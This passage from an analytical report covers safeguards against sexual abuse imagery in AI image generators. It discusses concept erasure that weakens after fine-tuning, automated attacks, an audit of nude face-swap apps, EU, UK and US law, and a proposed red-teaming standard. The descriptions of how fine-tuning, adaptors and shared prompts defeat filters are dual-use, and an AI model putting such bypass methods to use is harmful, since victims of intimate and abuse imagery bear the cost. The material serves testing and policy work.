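Creţu and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can restore a concept missing from a model's training data, so an open-weight model needs a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. Researchers have made some progress in keeping fine-tuning from weakening safeguards by accident. Li and colleagues used seven methods to erase guns from an image generator, then fine-tuned those models on pictures of a dog. The table shows how often guns reappeared in the models' images, by a basic measure and under an automated attack.

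| Method | Basic measure, before | Basic measure, after | Automated attack, before | Automated attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| FMN | 26% | 30% | 64% | 70% |
| SPM | 22% | 24% | 60% | 68% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

*"Before" and "after" refer to fine-tuning on pictures of a dog.*

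Every method became weaker on both measures, even though the pictures had nothing to do with guns. But ResAlign, a 2025 method designed to survive fine-tuning, did not weaken on either measure when the researchers trained an adaptor instead. A second automated attack became less successful against some of the models after fine-tuning.

SHACE, Li and colleagues' 2026 method, held up best overall. It also worked fairly well with two kinds of fine-tuning they had not used to design it. They report that it kept suppressing guns as they increased fine-tuning from 200 to 600 steps (a step is one small adjustment to the model). This is encouraging, but it does not show what would happen in a much longer run.

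A test before release can even lead a developer to choose the safeguard that will be weaker after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues compared SHACE, which includes protection against fine-tuning, with a version without it. Before fine-tuning, the automated attack succeeded 10% of the time against SHACE and 4% against the other version. After fine-tuning on the dog, those rates rose to 16% and 44%.

These experiments cover only accidental weakening of safeguards, and none of the methods is guaranteed to stop someone who deliberately retrains a model on the erased concept. Li and colleagues argue that safety should be a "lifecycle property", with further checks after a model is adapted. A developer can do some of this checking before release by fine-tuning copies of the model on harmless subjects and retesting them, but it cannot anticipate every adaptation.

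### Testing products already on sale

Outsiders can also test the products that people use. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) audited 155 face-swap services in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, which Mai and colleagues cite. They took apps from Apple's and Google's stores and tried to put the face of a clothed person onto a nude body. To keep real people out of the results, they used four pairs of AI-generated images, showing men and women with light and dark skin.

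Of the 155 apps, 109 (70%) allowed all four swaps, 16 allowed some and 30 allowed none. None of the app descriptions mentioned making nude images, so a store that looked only for suspicious advertising would have missed all of them. Some apps warned users not to upload explicit material but completed the swap anyway.

On Apple's store, 80% of the apps allowed all four swaps, compared with 59% on Google's. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that the stores' rules may explain the difference, since Google required apps with generative AI to block restricted content and Apple had no specific rule. Among the 16 apps with inconsistent filters, eight failed only on images of people with dark skin and three only on images of people with light skin. A test with a single pair of images could have missed many of these failures.

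The audit is much stronger evidence about the apps that failed than about the 30 that passed. An app that randomly allowed half of such swaps would refuse four in a row one time in 16. The researchers also did not try to get around any filters. The results can go out of date, because an update could add or remove a filter, and 43 of the listings first collected were no longer available by the time of testing. But the test is cheap to repeat, because many of the apps were free and the average price of the others was between about $5 and $8, depending on their test result.

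## Does the law demand proof, or only reasonable safeguards?

No law discussed here requires proof that a generator cannot produce prohibited images. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned image generators that foreseeably produce CSAM or intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the companies supplying them have taken adequate precautions. The UK and some US states mainly punish people who make a generator to produce such images, so their laws don't cover most general-purpose generators. The EU's rule comes closest to a testable standard, but it sets no numerical threshold.

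### The EU's two new bans

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It adds two entries to Article 5, the list of banned practices. One concerns realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other concerns CSAM. The bans can apply to any AI system, including a general-purpose image generator, although the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* names only one kind of product in its title.

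A provider, meaning a company that puts a system on the market or into service, breaks the law in either of two situations:

- Producing the material is the system's intended purpose.
- Producing it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no "significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

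An organisation that merely uses a system breaks the law only if it does so in order to make prohibited content, so it does not break the law if it generates such an image by accident.

The ban on intimate images is narrower than most people's idea of NCII. Recital 12, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, excludes cartoons, unidentifiable people, and partial nudity with the intimate parts covered. Seck and Maier pointed out in March 2026, when the ban was still a draft, that many of Grok's pictures of women in bikinis would therefore fall outside it.

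### All the conditions have to hold

Summaries of the law disagree about how the conditions for banning general-purpose systems combine. Radel-Cormann (2026), in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, writes that the prohibitions "also apply" when a system lacks adequate safeguards, as if this were a separate ground for a ban. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, leaves out foreseeability and reports that providers may not market AI systems without adequate safeguards. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, the international association of reporting hotlines, treats the conditions as cumulative, so all of them must hold before the ban applies.

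INHOPE's reading is right. The Official Journal text puts the foreseeable outcome and the missing safeguards in one numbered point, joined by "and". Recital 12 also describes exactly two cases in which the ban covers a provider, and missing safeguards are only part of the second.

If a generator with poor filters once produced an intimate image of a real person and nobody could reproduce the result, selling the generator would be illegal under Radel-Cormann's version but is legal under the actual text, because the outcome is not reproducible. The actual text also permits selling a generator whose underlying model readily produces such images, if its safeguards are good enough.

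The safeguards must prevent the material and also correct misuse that comes to light, so a company with an excellent filter that ignored every complaint would presumably fall short. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief from the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, had proposed covering only systems whose providers lacked adequate safeguards and also took no corrective action. The adopted wording seems to cover systems whose providers fail at either one.

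### What the key phrases mean

"Reasonably foreseeable" is the easiest condition to meet, because after the Grok episode any developer of an image-editing tool has reason to expect that some people will ask it to undress somebody.

"Reproducible" is harder to interpret, and the regulation does not define it. A diffusion model returns the same picture whenever it receives the same prompt and the same starting noise. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can save both, so even a one-in-a-million image from an open-weight model is literally reproducible. Customers of a closed-weight service usually can't choose the noise, so the same image might never appear again. The legislators probably meant something looser, that people can get this kind of image again without extraordinary luck. That depends on how often the model produces such images, and the regulation sets no threshold for this rate.

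It is also unclear whether regulators should judge reproducibility with the safeguards on or off. Judging with them off seems the better reading, because the article refers to a system's design, training and capabilities when it describes the outcome, and deals with safeguards separately. Many general-purpose generators would then meet the condition, and their compliance would depend almost entirely on their safeguards. If regulators judged with the safeguards on, the condition would largely repeat the question of whether the safeguards work.

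Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. This is a weaker standard than "reliably prevent" suggests, since that phrase sounds close to a guarantee. But recitals guide courts in reading a law and do not bind them as its articles do, so a strict court could still require a provider's safeguards to prevent the material reliably.

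The EU's rule is closest to meaning (b) of "cannot", that no attacker with a stated budget will succeed. It covers attackers who misuse the system in foreseeable ways and may get around the safeguards, but don't significantly modify the system. The regulation doesn't state their budget of time, money or attempts, so a developer can't calculate whether it complies.

The regulation does not explicitly require a provider to test a general-purpose generator before release. The safeguards suggested in recital 12 include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering, limiting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints, but not red-teaming. Still, it is hard to see how a company could "demonstrably" reduce a likelihood it had never measured. For CSAM, recital 13 accepts red-teaming where national law provides a defence, but the regulation does not create one. A developer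 in a country without such a defence therefore has to demonstrate that its safeguards work without directly testing whether the generator can produce CSAM.

New guidelines may soon reduce some of these doubts. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. The ban has therefore taken effect before the guidance is final. The Commission described its earlier guidelines on Article 5 as non-binding and left authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

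### A closed service that rarely fails

Suppose a company runs a closed-weight service with good filters, and testers obtain a prohibited image in one of every 20,000 hostile attempts. An attacker would then need about 60,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success, or roughly a week of machine time at ten seconds each. This service is probably legal, because it has several of the safeguards suggested in recital 12 and an attentive operator would close the account long before the 60,000th attempt.

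The answer could change if all the failures come from one prompt that works every time, since people can share it. Once somebody reports that prompt, the company has to deal with it. If the company couldn't or didn't, it would probably break the ban despite its low average failure rate.

It is harder to say whether the company itself should have found the prompt. Its safeguards must take account of "known and reasonably foreseeable misuse". Published attacks are known, so a company whose service fell to one would have little excuse. But Kharlapenko and colleagues' new search broke generators that withstood almost all the published attacks. A company could foresee that somebody would eventually find a better attack, but not which prompts would work. The wording would let a regulator conclude either that developers must search for new attacks themselves or that withstanding the published ones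 is enough.

### An open-weight model that needs an adaptor

Suppose a downloadable model can draw nudity but not a particular woman, and somebody adds an adaptor trained on her photographs. The ban covers only outcomes that need no significant technical modification, and the regulation doesn't define "significant". Training an adaptor gives the model an ability it lacked, which sounds significant, but loading one that somebody else has trained may take little more than downloading a file. Courts could reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they looked at the change in the model or the user's effort.

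The base model's developer still has a fairly strong defence here, because the adaptor supplies the woman's likeness. A developer whose model can produce the prohibited material without an adaptor is in a weaker position. If the main safeguard is a filter that users can leave out when they run the model themselves, leaving it out is hardly a significant modification. Most of the measures in recital 12 work only while a company controls the service. The effects of data cleaning and refusal training stay with a downloaded model, but fine-tuning can undo them.

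The developer could also argue that a bare file of weights isn't an "AI system". The regulation refers elsewhere to systems "based on" models, which suggests that the two are different. However, recital 12 mentions open-source releases in discussing what corrections a provider can reasonably make, so the legislators seem to have expected the bans to apply to some such releases.

That passage helps open-source developers in another way. A provider's duties to address reported misuse depend on how it released the system, so regulators are unlikely to demand that a developer recall a model from thousands of private computers. This is fair, since nobody could do it. But it means a company can reduce its later duties by publishing the weights, which makes the quality of its safeguards at release much more important.

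Someone who packages the model and the adaptor as an app for making intimate images of the woman has no such defences, because the app is intended to produce that material. The amount of technical work that went into the app doesn't matter.

### An editing tool that obeys plain requests

An app that removes the clothes from an uploaded photograph whenever a user asks is the clearest case. The outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, users can get it without modifying the app, and no safeguard prevents it. Forbidding such requests in the terms of use would not help much if the app still carried them out.

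Whether the ban applies still depends on what the image shows. An image of a person in underwear may be humiliating but fall outside the ban. Reuters' reporters did not ask Grok for full nudity, so their results alone would not show a violation. A regulator would need to test for images that meet the legal definition.

Under the regulation, a system does not "manipulate" intimate material if it leaves the exposure of the intimate parts and the nature of any sexual activity unchanged. The maker of a face-swap app might claim this exception, because putting a clothed woman's face onto an existing picture of a nude body exposes nothing new.

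The claim would probably fail. The ban covers generating such images as well as manipulating them, and the app has generated a realistic nude image of a woman who was clothed in her own photograph. Under Recital 12, the body need not match her real one. The recital's examples of harmless manipulation are changes such as a new background or higher contrast. If this reading is right, many of the 109 apps that allowed every nude swap in Daffalla and colleagues' audit would now be illegal to offer in the EU.

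### Fines, and who can impose them

A company that breaks an Article 5 ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The 7% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million.

The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built into very large online platforms and, with some exceptions, systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect a company's premises, appoint outside experts, and order the company to give it access to a system and explain how the system works. It can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate. National authorities supervise most other products, which would include a small face-swap app built on somebody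 else's model.

Many of those authorities were far from ready when the European Parliament approved the ban. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reported in June that only eight of the 27 member states had designated one, and that even those had limited powers until their parliaments passed national laws. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that her office had the skills to enforce the AI Act but not yet the legal power. More countries may have acted since. If they have not, enforcement will be weakest for the small apps, in which outside testers have found some of the most blatant failures.

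### Laws about intent, design or function

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to create, possess or distribute a generator made for producing CSAM. According to Mai and colleagues, this covers programs and services made with that intention, but not those merely capable of producing CSAM. The Act also creates an offence for generators of intimate images. It allows ministers to authorise testing but does not require anyone to test.

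Under a law like this, a test showing that a generator can produce CSAM doesn't settle whether anybody has committed a crime. Mai and colleagues know of no prosecutions in England and Wales or the United States that could serve as a guide. They expect prosecutors to rely on circumstances, such as how somebody advertised a generator, where it circulated, and which prompts and filenames the police found with it.

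Where such evidence is missing, they suggest that measuring propensity and uplift might help. Propensity is how readily a model produces the prohibited material compared with other content. Uplift is how much an adaptor or tool adds to what people could do without it. An adaptor that turned harmless prompts into abusive images would score high on both, and its maker would struggle to argue that it had another purpose. However, researchers have mostly developed such measures for language models, and nobody has settled how much specialisation a court should accept as evidence of intent.

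In the American state laws that Mai and colleagues describe, small differences in wording have large effects. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or NCII. Taken literally, this would exempt a developer who also had any other purpose. Tennessee makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute or possess a tool designed for creating CSAM. Minnesota's law applies based on what a service does, regardless of intent. Whoever controls a website, program or other service may not let users "nudify" an image of an identifiable person, do it for them, or advertise that service.

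Minnesota makes an exception for services that demand substantial technical or artistic skill from the user. This would protect the maker of an ordinary photo editor in which a skilled artist could paint a nude body by hand. The exception serves a similar purpose to the EU's phrase about significant technical modification, but it depends on the user's skill rather than on how much the system is changed. Skill and modification do not always go together, since a skilled user might obtain a prohibited image through clever prompts alone, and a beginner could change a model a great deal by loading a ready-made adaptor.

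The table gives the likely result under each law for the three cases above.

| | Closed service that rarely fails | Open-weight model that needs an adaptor | Editing tool that undresses people on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably legal | Probably legal for the model's developer | Illegal |
| England and Wales | Legal | Legal, but an adaptor made for abuse is not | Depends on why somebody made it |
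| Texas | Legal | Legal for the model's developer | Legal unless this was the sole intent |
| Tennessee (CSAM only) | Legal | Legal for the model's developer | Depends on what it was designed for |
| Minnesota (nudification only) | Unclear | Probably legal if using it takes real skill | Illegal |

*The results concern only these rules for generators. Other laws may still apply, including those against making or sharing the images.*

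Minnesota's approach best helps developers know in advance whether they comply, because anyone can check whether a service undresses people in photographs. But it is hard to apply to general-purpose tools. Mai and colleagues point out that nudification relies on editing operations that are harmless and common in legitimate products, so someone has to distinguish this use from the others. It is also unclear what a service must do to avoid "allowing" something that its filters miss once in 20,000 attempts.

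The EU may soon have an offence based on purpose as well. INHOPE reports that the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in June 2026 on a revised directive that covers AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce CSAM. The directive still needs formal adoption.

### When a developer could be an accomplice

General criminal law can apply to developers even where no special offence exists. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility under German law in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analysed invented scenarios in which a user makes CSAM with somebody else's generator, then resolved their disagreements. No court has ruled on these scenarios, so the results are informed predictions.

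Under German law, a user who makes CSAM with an image generator is the main offender. The person responsible for the generator may be guilty of aiding and abetting. This has to be an individual, such as a company's legal representative, because German law does not hold companies criminally liable. A prosecutor must show intent rather than mere carelessness, but knowingly accepting the risk that somebody will make CSAM can count as intent.

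Safeguards matter as evidence of whether the developer accepted the risk that its model would produce prohibited content. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues consider liability unlikely if state-of-the-art moderation has reduced that risk to a tolerable level. A court may infer that the developer accepted the risk if moderation is missing or out of date. Terms of use that forbid CSAM do not protect the developer and may count against it, since they show that it was aware of the danger.

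The safeguards must be up to date when the user gains access to the model. Each request to a hosted service counts as new access, so the operator must keep improving its filters. For a downloadable model, access occurs at download, so it seems that a developer who leaves an old model online could face a stricter standard for each new download, even if the model was well protected when first released. If a third party has modified the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last.

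This reasoning could make developers nervous about testing, because a red-team report showing that a model can produce prohibited images also records that the developer knew. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that the risk assessments the AI Act requires for some systems ought to reveal the possibility of CSAM, and that complying with such rules can affect how a court judges intent.

But avoiding tests is a poor defence. Developers with technical expertise would struggle to persuade a court that they believed nobody would misuse a generator, and missing safeguards count against them whether or not they tested. A developer who tests, fixes the problems found and keeps the records has much better evidence of having taken the risk seriously. A developer who finds a serious failure and releases the model anyway is in the worst position.

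### The dispute over vague wording

Hardly anyone in this debate asks for a guarantee. Seck and Maier, of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, accept that no safeguard can fully prevent NCII and CSAM, and they welcomed the decision to ban only systems that lack effective safeguards. But they objected that each company would decide for itself what "effective" meant. They wanted the law to require detailed explanations of how safeguards work and how well they should perform, in a form that independent technologists could test.

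The final text lists possible measures, and the word "demonstrably" suggests that a provider should have evidence. The AI Office can demand explanations and access, but the new provisions do not require a provider to publish its test results or let independent researchers check them. Outsiders can try the product, as Reuters and the face-swap auditors did, but they usually can't learn what the company measured before release.

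Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann worry more about punishing developers who did their best. Since nobody can rule out that users will find a way around a safeguard, they argue that only providers without adequate precautions should be liable. They also argue that the EU should not ban systems whose safeguards can be bypassed only with considerable effort. If somebody strips the safeguards from an open model and builds a new product on it, they think the ban should apply to the new product. They also want providers to review and test their safeguards regularly, and to give users a way to report weaknesses.

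This seems right about liability, but "considerable effort" is as vague as the phrases in the law, and getting prohibited content takes almost no effort once somebody shares a working prompt. A provider that deserves protection when somebody first finds the prompt may not deserve it a month later, which is a good reason for the law to require correction as well as prevention.

The legislators defended the open wording mainly as proportionate. According to Recital 14, the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, and the limit to "reasonable and adequate" measures helps keep that interference justified. Recital 12 says that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capabilities themselves, and that safeguards should be reasonable for the specific system. A small open-source project might be unable to follow a rule written for a large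 chatbot, and a list of required filters would soon be out of date.

A fixed limit on the failure rate would be clearer, but it could easily mislead because the measured rate depends heavily on which prompts are used and how the images are judged. A law that capped the rate at 2% without specifying both would mostly reward companies for choosing easy prompts and lenient judging.

The reference to the state of the art could let an industry with poor safeguards set itself a low standard. Recital 12 partly guards against this because safeguards must also demonstrably work. Copying a careless competitor is therefore not enough. The opposite danger is that companies facing fines of 7% of turnover will block a great deal of lawful nudity to be safe. Seck and Maier warned legislators to be realistic about that trade-off.

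Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, told Soares that the ban would cost most AI providers very little because they "already comply". That may be true of the largest companies. But a provider's safeguards may be inadequate, and until regulators or courts say how much prevention is enough, neither Gregorová nor the providers can know which of them comply.

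## What would a reasonable testing standard require?

Under the EU's ban, an image generator needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, but a developer cannot tell from those words how hard to attack its own product or what result is good enough. A reasonable standard would require the developer to specify the kind of attacker its generator should withstand, set the size of the test and the pass mark before starting, and let outsiders do much of the attacking. Campaigners and companies have already proposed many of the steps in such a standard but have said much less about how much testing is enough.

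### What existing proposals would require

Many large AI companies have signed up to the principles in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which Thorn wrote with All Tech Is Human and companies including Stability AI and Hugging Face. Under these principles, developers should red-team for CSAM throughout development, as far as the law allows, and use the findings to make the next version less likely to comply with the same requests. Companies that host models should assess each one and put it in one of four categories.

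| Category | What the model can do | What a host should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is incapable of producing CSAM | No special restriction |
| 2a | It produces CSAM when explicitly asked | Fix it first, or offer it only as a hosted service |
| 2b | It produces CSAM without being explicitly asked | The same as for 2a |
| 2c | Somebody optimised it to produce CSAM | Never host it |

Nobody can currently show that a general-purpose generator belongs in category 1. Category 2a has no minimum rate, so it covers both a model that complies at the first request and one that complies once in ten million attempts. Thorn offers testers a set of prompts known to have produced abuse images from particular models, and warns that the set "should not be treated as providing assurance" that a model is safe. Yet its model card template includes a question about whether the model is incapable of producing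 CSAM. An honest developer of a general-purpose model could answer only that it doesn't know. It would be more useful to ask how many attempts the testers made and what the model produced.

In December 2025, AISI and Thorn published a voluntary protocol, *Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention* (CSEA means child sexual exploitation and abuse). AISI describes it as "practical and proportionate" guidance for developers and for sites that host models. It covers monitoring, access controls, and ways to make models harder to prompt or adapt for CSAM, and it lists unsolved technical problems. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, the UK technology minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), did not commit to making the protocol mandatory but said that "no option is off the table".

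When the protocol came out, Thorn (2025) said it also wants technical standards that outside auditors can check. It led the effort to start one at IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standards. IEEE approved the project in March 2024. The project covers open and closed models, from development to maintenance. The working group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to a ballot, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design one year of progress*. IEEE's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children* lists the standard without a publication year, which suggests that it is still a draft.

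In *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation calls for an AI bill that would require developers to test systems before release "to ensure they cannot be adapted to generate CSAM". It points out that the UK's new testing defence permits tests but does not require them, which is a fair criticism. But no test can ensure that a model cannot be adapted, and the evidence suggests that open-weight models are easy to adapt. Taken literally, the proposal would therefore ban nearly every capable open-weight image model. Kale and colleagues call for governments to require a child-safety risk assessment before deployment, which is more achievable because a developer can always complete an assessment, even if the result is bad.

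### What developers publish about their tests

OpenAI (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Mistral AI and Stability AI among the other companies that have adopted Thorn's principles. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to evaluating its models for child safety before release and to publishing an annual transparency report from 2025. Runway says its approach closely follows the same principles.

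These commitments produce reports about process. According to Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025), companies could commit to the principles alone or also to the detailed measures, and all of them agreed to share their progress. The earlier *Three-Month Report Card* (2024) graded the visual-effects company Metaphysic on nine sub-principles and found no current gaps in four, some progress in three and no start on one, while the last did not apply. A customer can learn from the report card whether a company has begun red-teaming, but not how often its generator fails. TechTarget quotes a researcher on preventing sexual violence who welcomed the principles and then asked how to measure effectiveness.

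Kale and colleagues write that developers typically disclose only high-level descriptions of their safeguards. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 is more informative because it gives separate figures for the model and its filters. But its fixed set of prompts cannot show how long a persistent attacker would need to succeed. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse* points out that the legal ban on such tests for CSAM makes the company's safeguards harder to validate.

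### Stating the claim and covering the product

A testable standard has to begin with the claim being tested, because testers can't choose a sample or a method until they know which attacker they are imitating. The claim should name the prohibited content, the exact version of the system, and the attacker's skill, money, time and access. It should also state how many attempts the attacker gets. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could get past the safeguards of AI systems in general about half the time when given ten attempts. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, a single attempt would succeed about 7% of the time. A developer could therefore report a success rate of about 7% or 50% for the same system, depending on whether it allowed each attacker one attempt or ten.

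The test also has to cover everything the product does. Suppose a generator works in 20 languages and has three main functions: drawing from text, editing an uploaded photograph, and revising a picture over a long conversation. That makes 60 combinations. If testers spread 3,000 attempts evenly and find nothing, the overall failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but each combination has had only 50 attempts, so its rate could be as high as 6%. Attackers will look for the worst combination. A company that can't test them all could launch with fewer, and Thorn recommends leaving out languages in which a company cannot protect its users.

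### Judges, sample sizes and outsiders

A reasonable standard would require testers to check any automatic judge against human ratings of images from the generator being tested, because the recall of these judges varies widely. Testers should report the results separately by skin tone, sex and apparent age, since an average could hide a gap like the one in OpenAI's classifier for abuse images.

The developer should fix the sample size, the pass mark and the rule for stopping before the first attempt. Otherwise it could stop when the results looked good, or rerun the test until it passed. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) give good advice on this in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, although they write about AI misuse in general. Because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, they recommend tests large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would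 matter. They add that a finding of "no significant difference" does not show safety, because a small study may miss a real difference. To show safety, the result has to fall within limits chosen beforehand. They would like the national AI institutes to register such plans and review the methods before anyone collects data.

Some of the testers should come from outside the company and be free to adapt their attacks as they learn. Employees benefit from knowing how the safeguards work, but they may share the designers' blind spots. Outsiders need more than a customer account to find weaknesses efficiently. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal monitoring models for tests of biological misuse. An image company could do the same for tests involving consenting adults.

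### Open weights, pass marks and changes

For an open-weight model, the standard should require tests of adapted copies as well as the original. Testers would have a stated amount of money and time to try to restore a removed capability, using a harmless proxy, and would report how far they got. Most current models would probably fail any demanding version of this test, since Creţu and colleagues found that existing adaptation methods take under an hour. A regulator would then have to decide whether to allow the release anyway. One answer, already in Thorn's principles, is that if the developer can't fix a model that produces CSAM, people should be able to use it only through a hosted service.

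Pass marks should depend on severity. A company might accept that one hostile request in 100 produces a picture too bloody for its rules, but that rate would be much too lenient for intimate images of real people. Developers in most countries cannot lawfully measure the rate for CSAM, so the pass mark has to apply to something they can measure, such as the share of a hotline's material that the output filter catches. Thorn suggests another option, connecting the generator directly to a classifier so that testers receive a score and nobody sees a picture. This might not be lawful everywhere, and Thorn advises developers to consult lawyers first.

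The standard must also say when a result expires. Thorn recommends new red-teaming when an update measurably increases a model's capabilities in risky areas. This is slightly circular, because a developer has to test the update to find out whether those capabilities have increased. A simpler rule would require a short fixed test after every change, and the full test after a new feature, a new model, a looser filter or the publication of an attack that works on similar products.

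Incident reports reveal failures that testing missed. A company should give users an easy way to report prohibited images, tell the regulator about serious failures by a fixed deadline, and add each failure to its tests. Software companies have long had procedures for reporting security flaws privately, and AISI has explored how to adapt them for AI safeguards.

### A worked example

Imagine a closed-weight service that edits uploaded photographs. Its developer makes the following claim about NCII:

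*Of skilled attackers who each make up to 1,000 attempts, fewer than one in ten will obtain a realistic picture showing the intimate parts of an adult whose photograph they uploaded.*

The claim is stated in terms of attackers rather than attempts because one person's attempts are not independent. A tester who finds a promising weakness will keep exploiting it, which the usual formula does not account for. Different testers' results are closer to independent if the testers don't share notes.

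The company first tests its judge, a program that flags pictures for people to review. In a secure setting, with the image generator's safeguards off, the company makes pictures from photographs of volunteers who have agreed to this use, and reviewers select 300 clear violations. The judge flags 285 of them, a recall of 95%. Allowing for sampling error, its true recall is probably at least 92%, and the company assumes 90% to leave a margin.

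If one attacker in ten would succeed and the judge notices 90% of successes, each tester has a 9% chance of producing a recorded failure. The company needs enough testers, n, that a clean result would then be unlikely:

(1 − 0.1 × 0.9)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 32. The company therefore hires 32 outside testers, some of whom use automated searches, and gives each of them 1,000 attempts with the volunteers' photographs. At ten seconds an attempt, the 32,000 attempts take about 89 machine-hours. The testers cost far more than the machine time, at $128,000 if each works for a week for $4,000.

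The company also sends 3,000 harmless requests, including ones for swimwear advertisements, classical nudes and medical pictures. It decides beforehand that it must be confident the system blocks fewer than 2% of such requests.

Suppose no tester succeeds and the service blocks 45 of the harmless requests, or 1.5%. Allowing for chance, both results meet the pass marks. The company releases the feature to 1% of its users, has people review a random sample of the pictures, and offers the feature to everyone two weeks later if the reviewers find nothing prohibited.

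This is much more than most developers have published, but the result is still modest. If 100 attackers like the testers tried the service, up to about ten might succeed, and one of them could share the method. To lower this limit from one attacker in ten to one in 100, the company would need 332 testers. The result also depends on who volunteered. If the testers used photographs of 200 people, the safeguards could still fail completely for about 1.5% of similar people, and perhaps for a larger share of people unlike them. The test also provides no direct evidence about CSAM, so the company would have to rely on component tests, proxies and checks of its filters for that.

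Good services would sometimes fail under this rule too. If only one attacker in 100 could succeed, the service would fail the test about one time in four. The company could instead plan for 51 testers and allow one success, which gives the same limit. This service would then fail only about 8% of the time. The company would have to choose this plan before starting, and it would still have to fix the weakness that the successful tester found.

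### Joining the evidence in a safety case

The 32 clean results support only one step in the argument for release. The company also has to show, for example, that attackers can't simply open more accounts and make 100,000 attempts. Engineers set out such arguments in a safety case, which AISI defines as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in a particular context. In May 2025, AISI published an example for safeguards against misuse. For the imaginary photo editor, the main steps might be these:

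| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Few attackers succeed within 1,000 attempts | 32 testers found nothing | A better attack than any they tried |
| The judge would have noticed a success | It caught 285 of 300 known violations | Violations unlike those 300 |
| Attackers can't cheaply make more attempts | Testers tried to open extra accounts | A supply of stolen accounts |
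| The company quickly stops what gets through | Staff found violations planted as a drill | A sudden surge in use |
| The released system is the tested one | Version records | An unrecorded change to a filter |

The last column is the most useful because it gives reviewers something specific to challenge and shows the company which events should reopen the case. For example, if someone starts selling stolen accounts in bulk, the third claim fails and the first no longer provides much assurance, even though the generator hasn't changed.

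Each product needs its own case. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from a British security think tank, notes that one model can be used in many systems with different risks. For example, a business customer that buys the same model without the account checks could not reuse this argument.

A safety case can also make weak evidence look impressive, especially when the people who write it want to release the product. A regulator should therefore have it reviewed by someone independent who can demand the underlying data. Even then, the reviewer can judge only the dangers that somebody has thought of.

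### Is any failure rate acceptable?

Some campaigners will object to "fewer than one in ten" on principle, because nobody would license a camera that produced abuse images for one criminal in ten. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reject the idea that synthetic material is fundamentally less harmful because it seems to have no direct victim. Offenders also use generators to make new images of children who have already been abused. If each image is a serious wrong, setting a permitted rate can look like allowing some of those wrongs.

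The best reply is that the limit describes what the evidence shows and does not excuse any prohibited image. A company that reports zero failures and says its product cannot fail runs the same risk as one that states a limit, but does not report how large that risk could be. A standard can combine the two positions by requiring the company to close every route to CSAM or NCII that it knows about before release, however rare, and applying the statistical limit only to failures that nobody has found.

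There is real disagreement over open-weight models, because blocking every known route to prohibited content would mean preventing fine-tuning. Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, so a ban on new ones would at least target the main source. It would not remove the models that people have already downloaded, and it would take useful tools from many people who have done nothing wrong. A legislature could reasonably decide either way, but it should debate the measure openly as a ban and not present it as a test that developers might pass.

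### Harmful compared with what?

A second dispute is about whether to measure what a generator can do or what it adds to the tools people already have. Vaccaro and colleagues favour the second and call it harmful capability uplift. Some participants attempt a task with ordinary tools, others attempt it with the AI system as well, and the AI system also attempts it alone. The uplift U is the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it:

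U = (people with AI) / (people alone)

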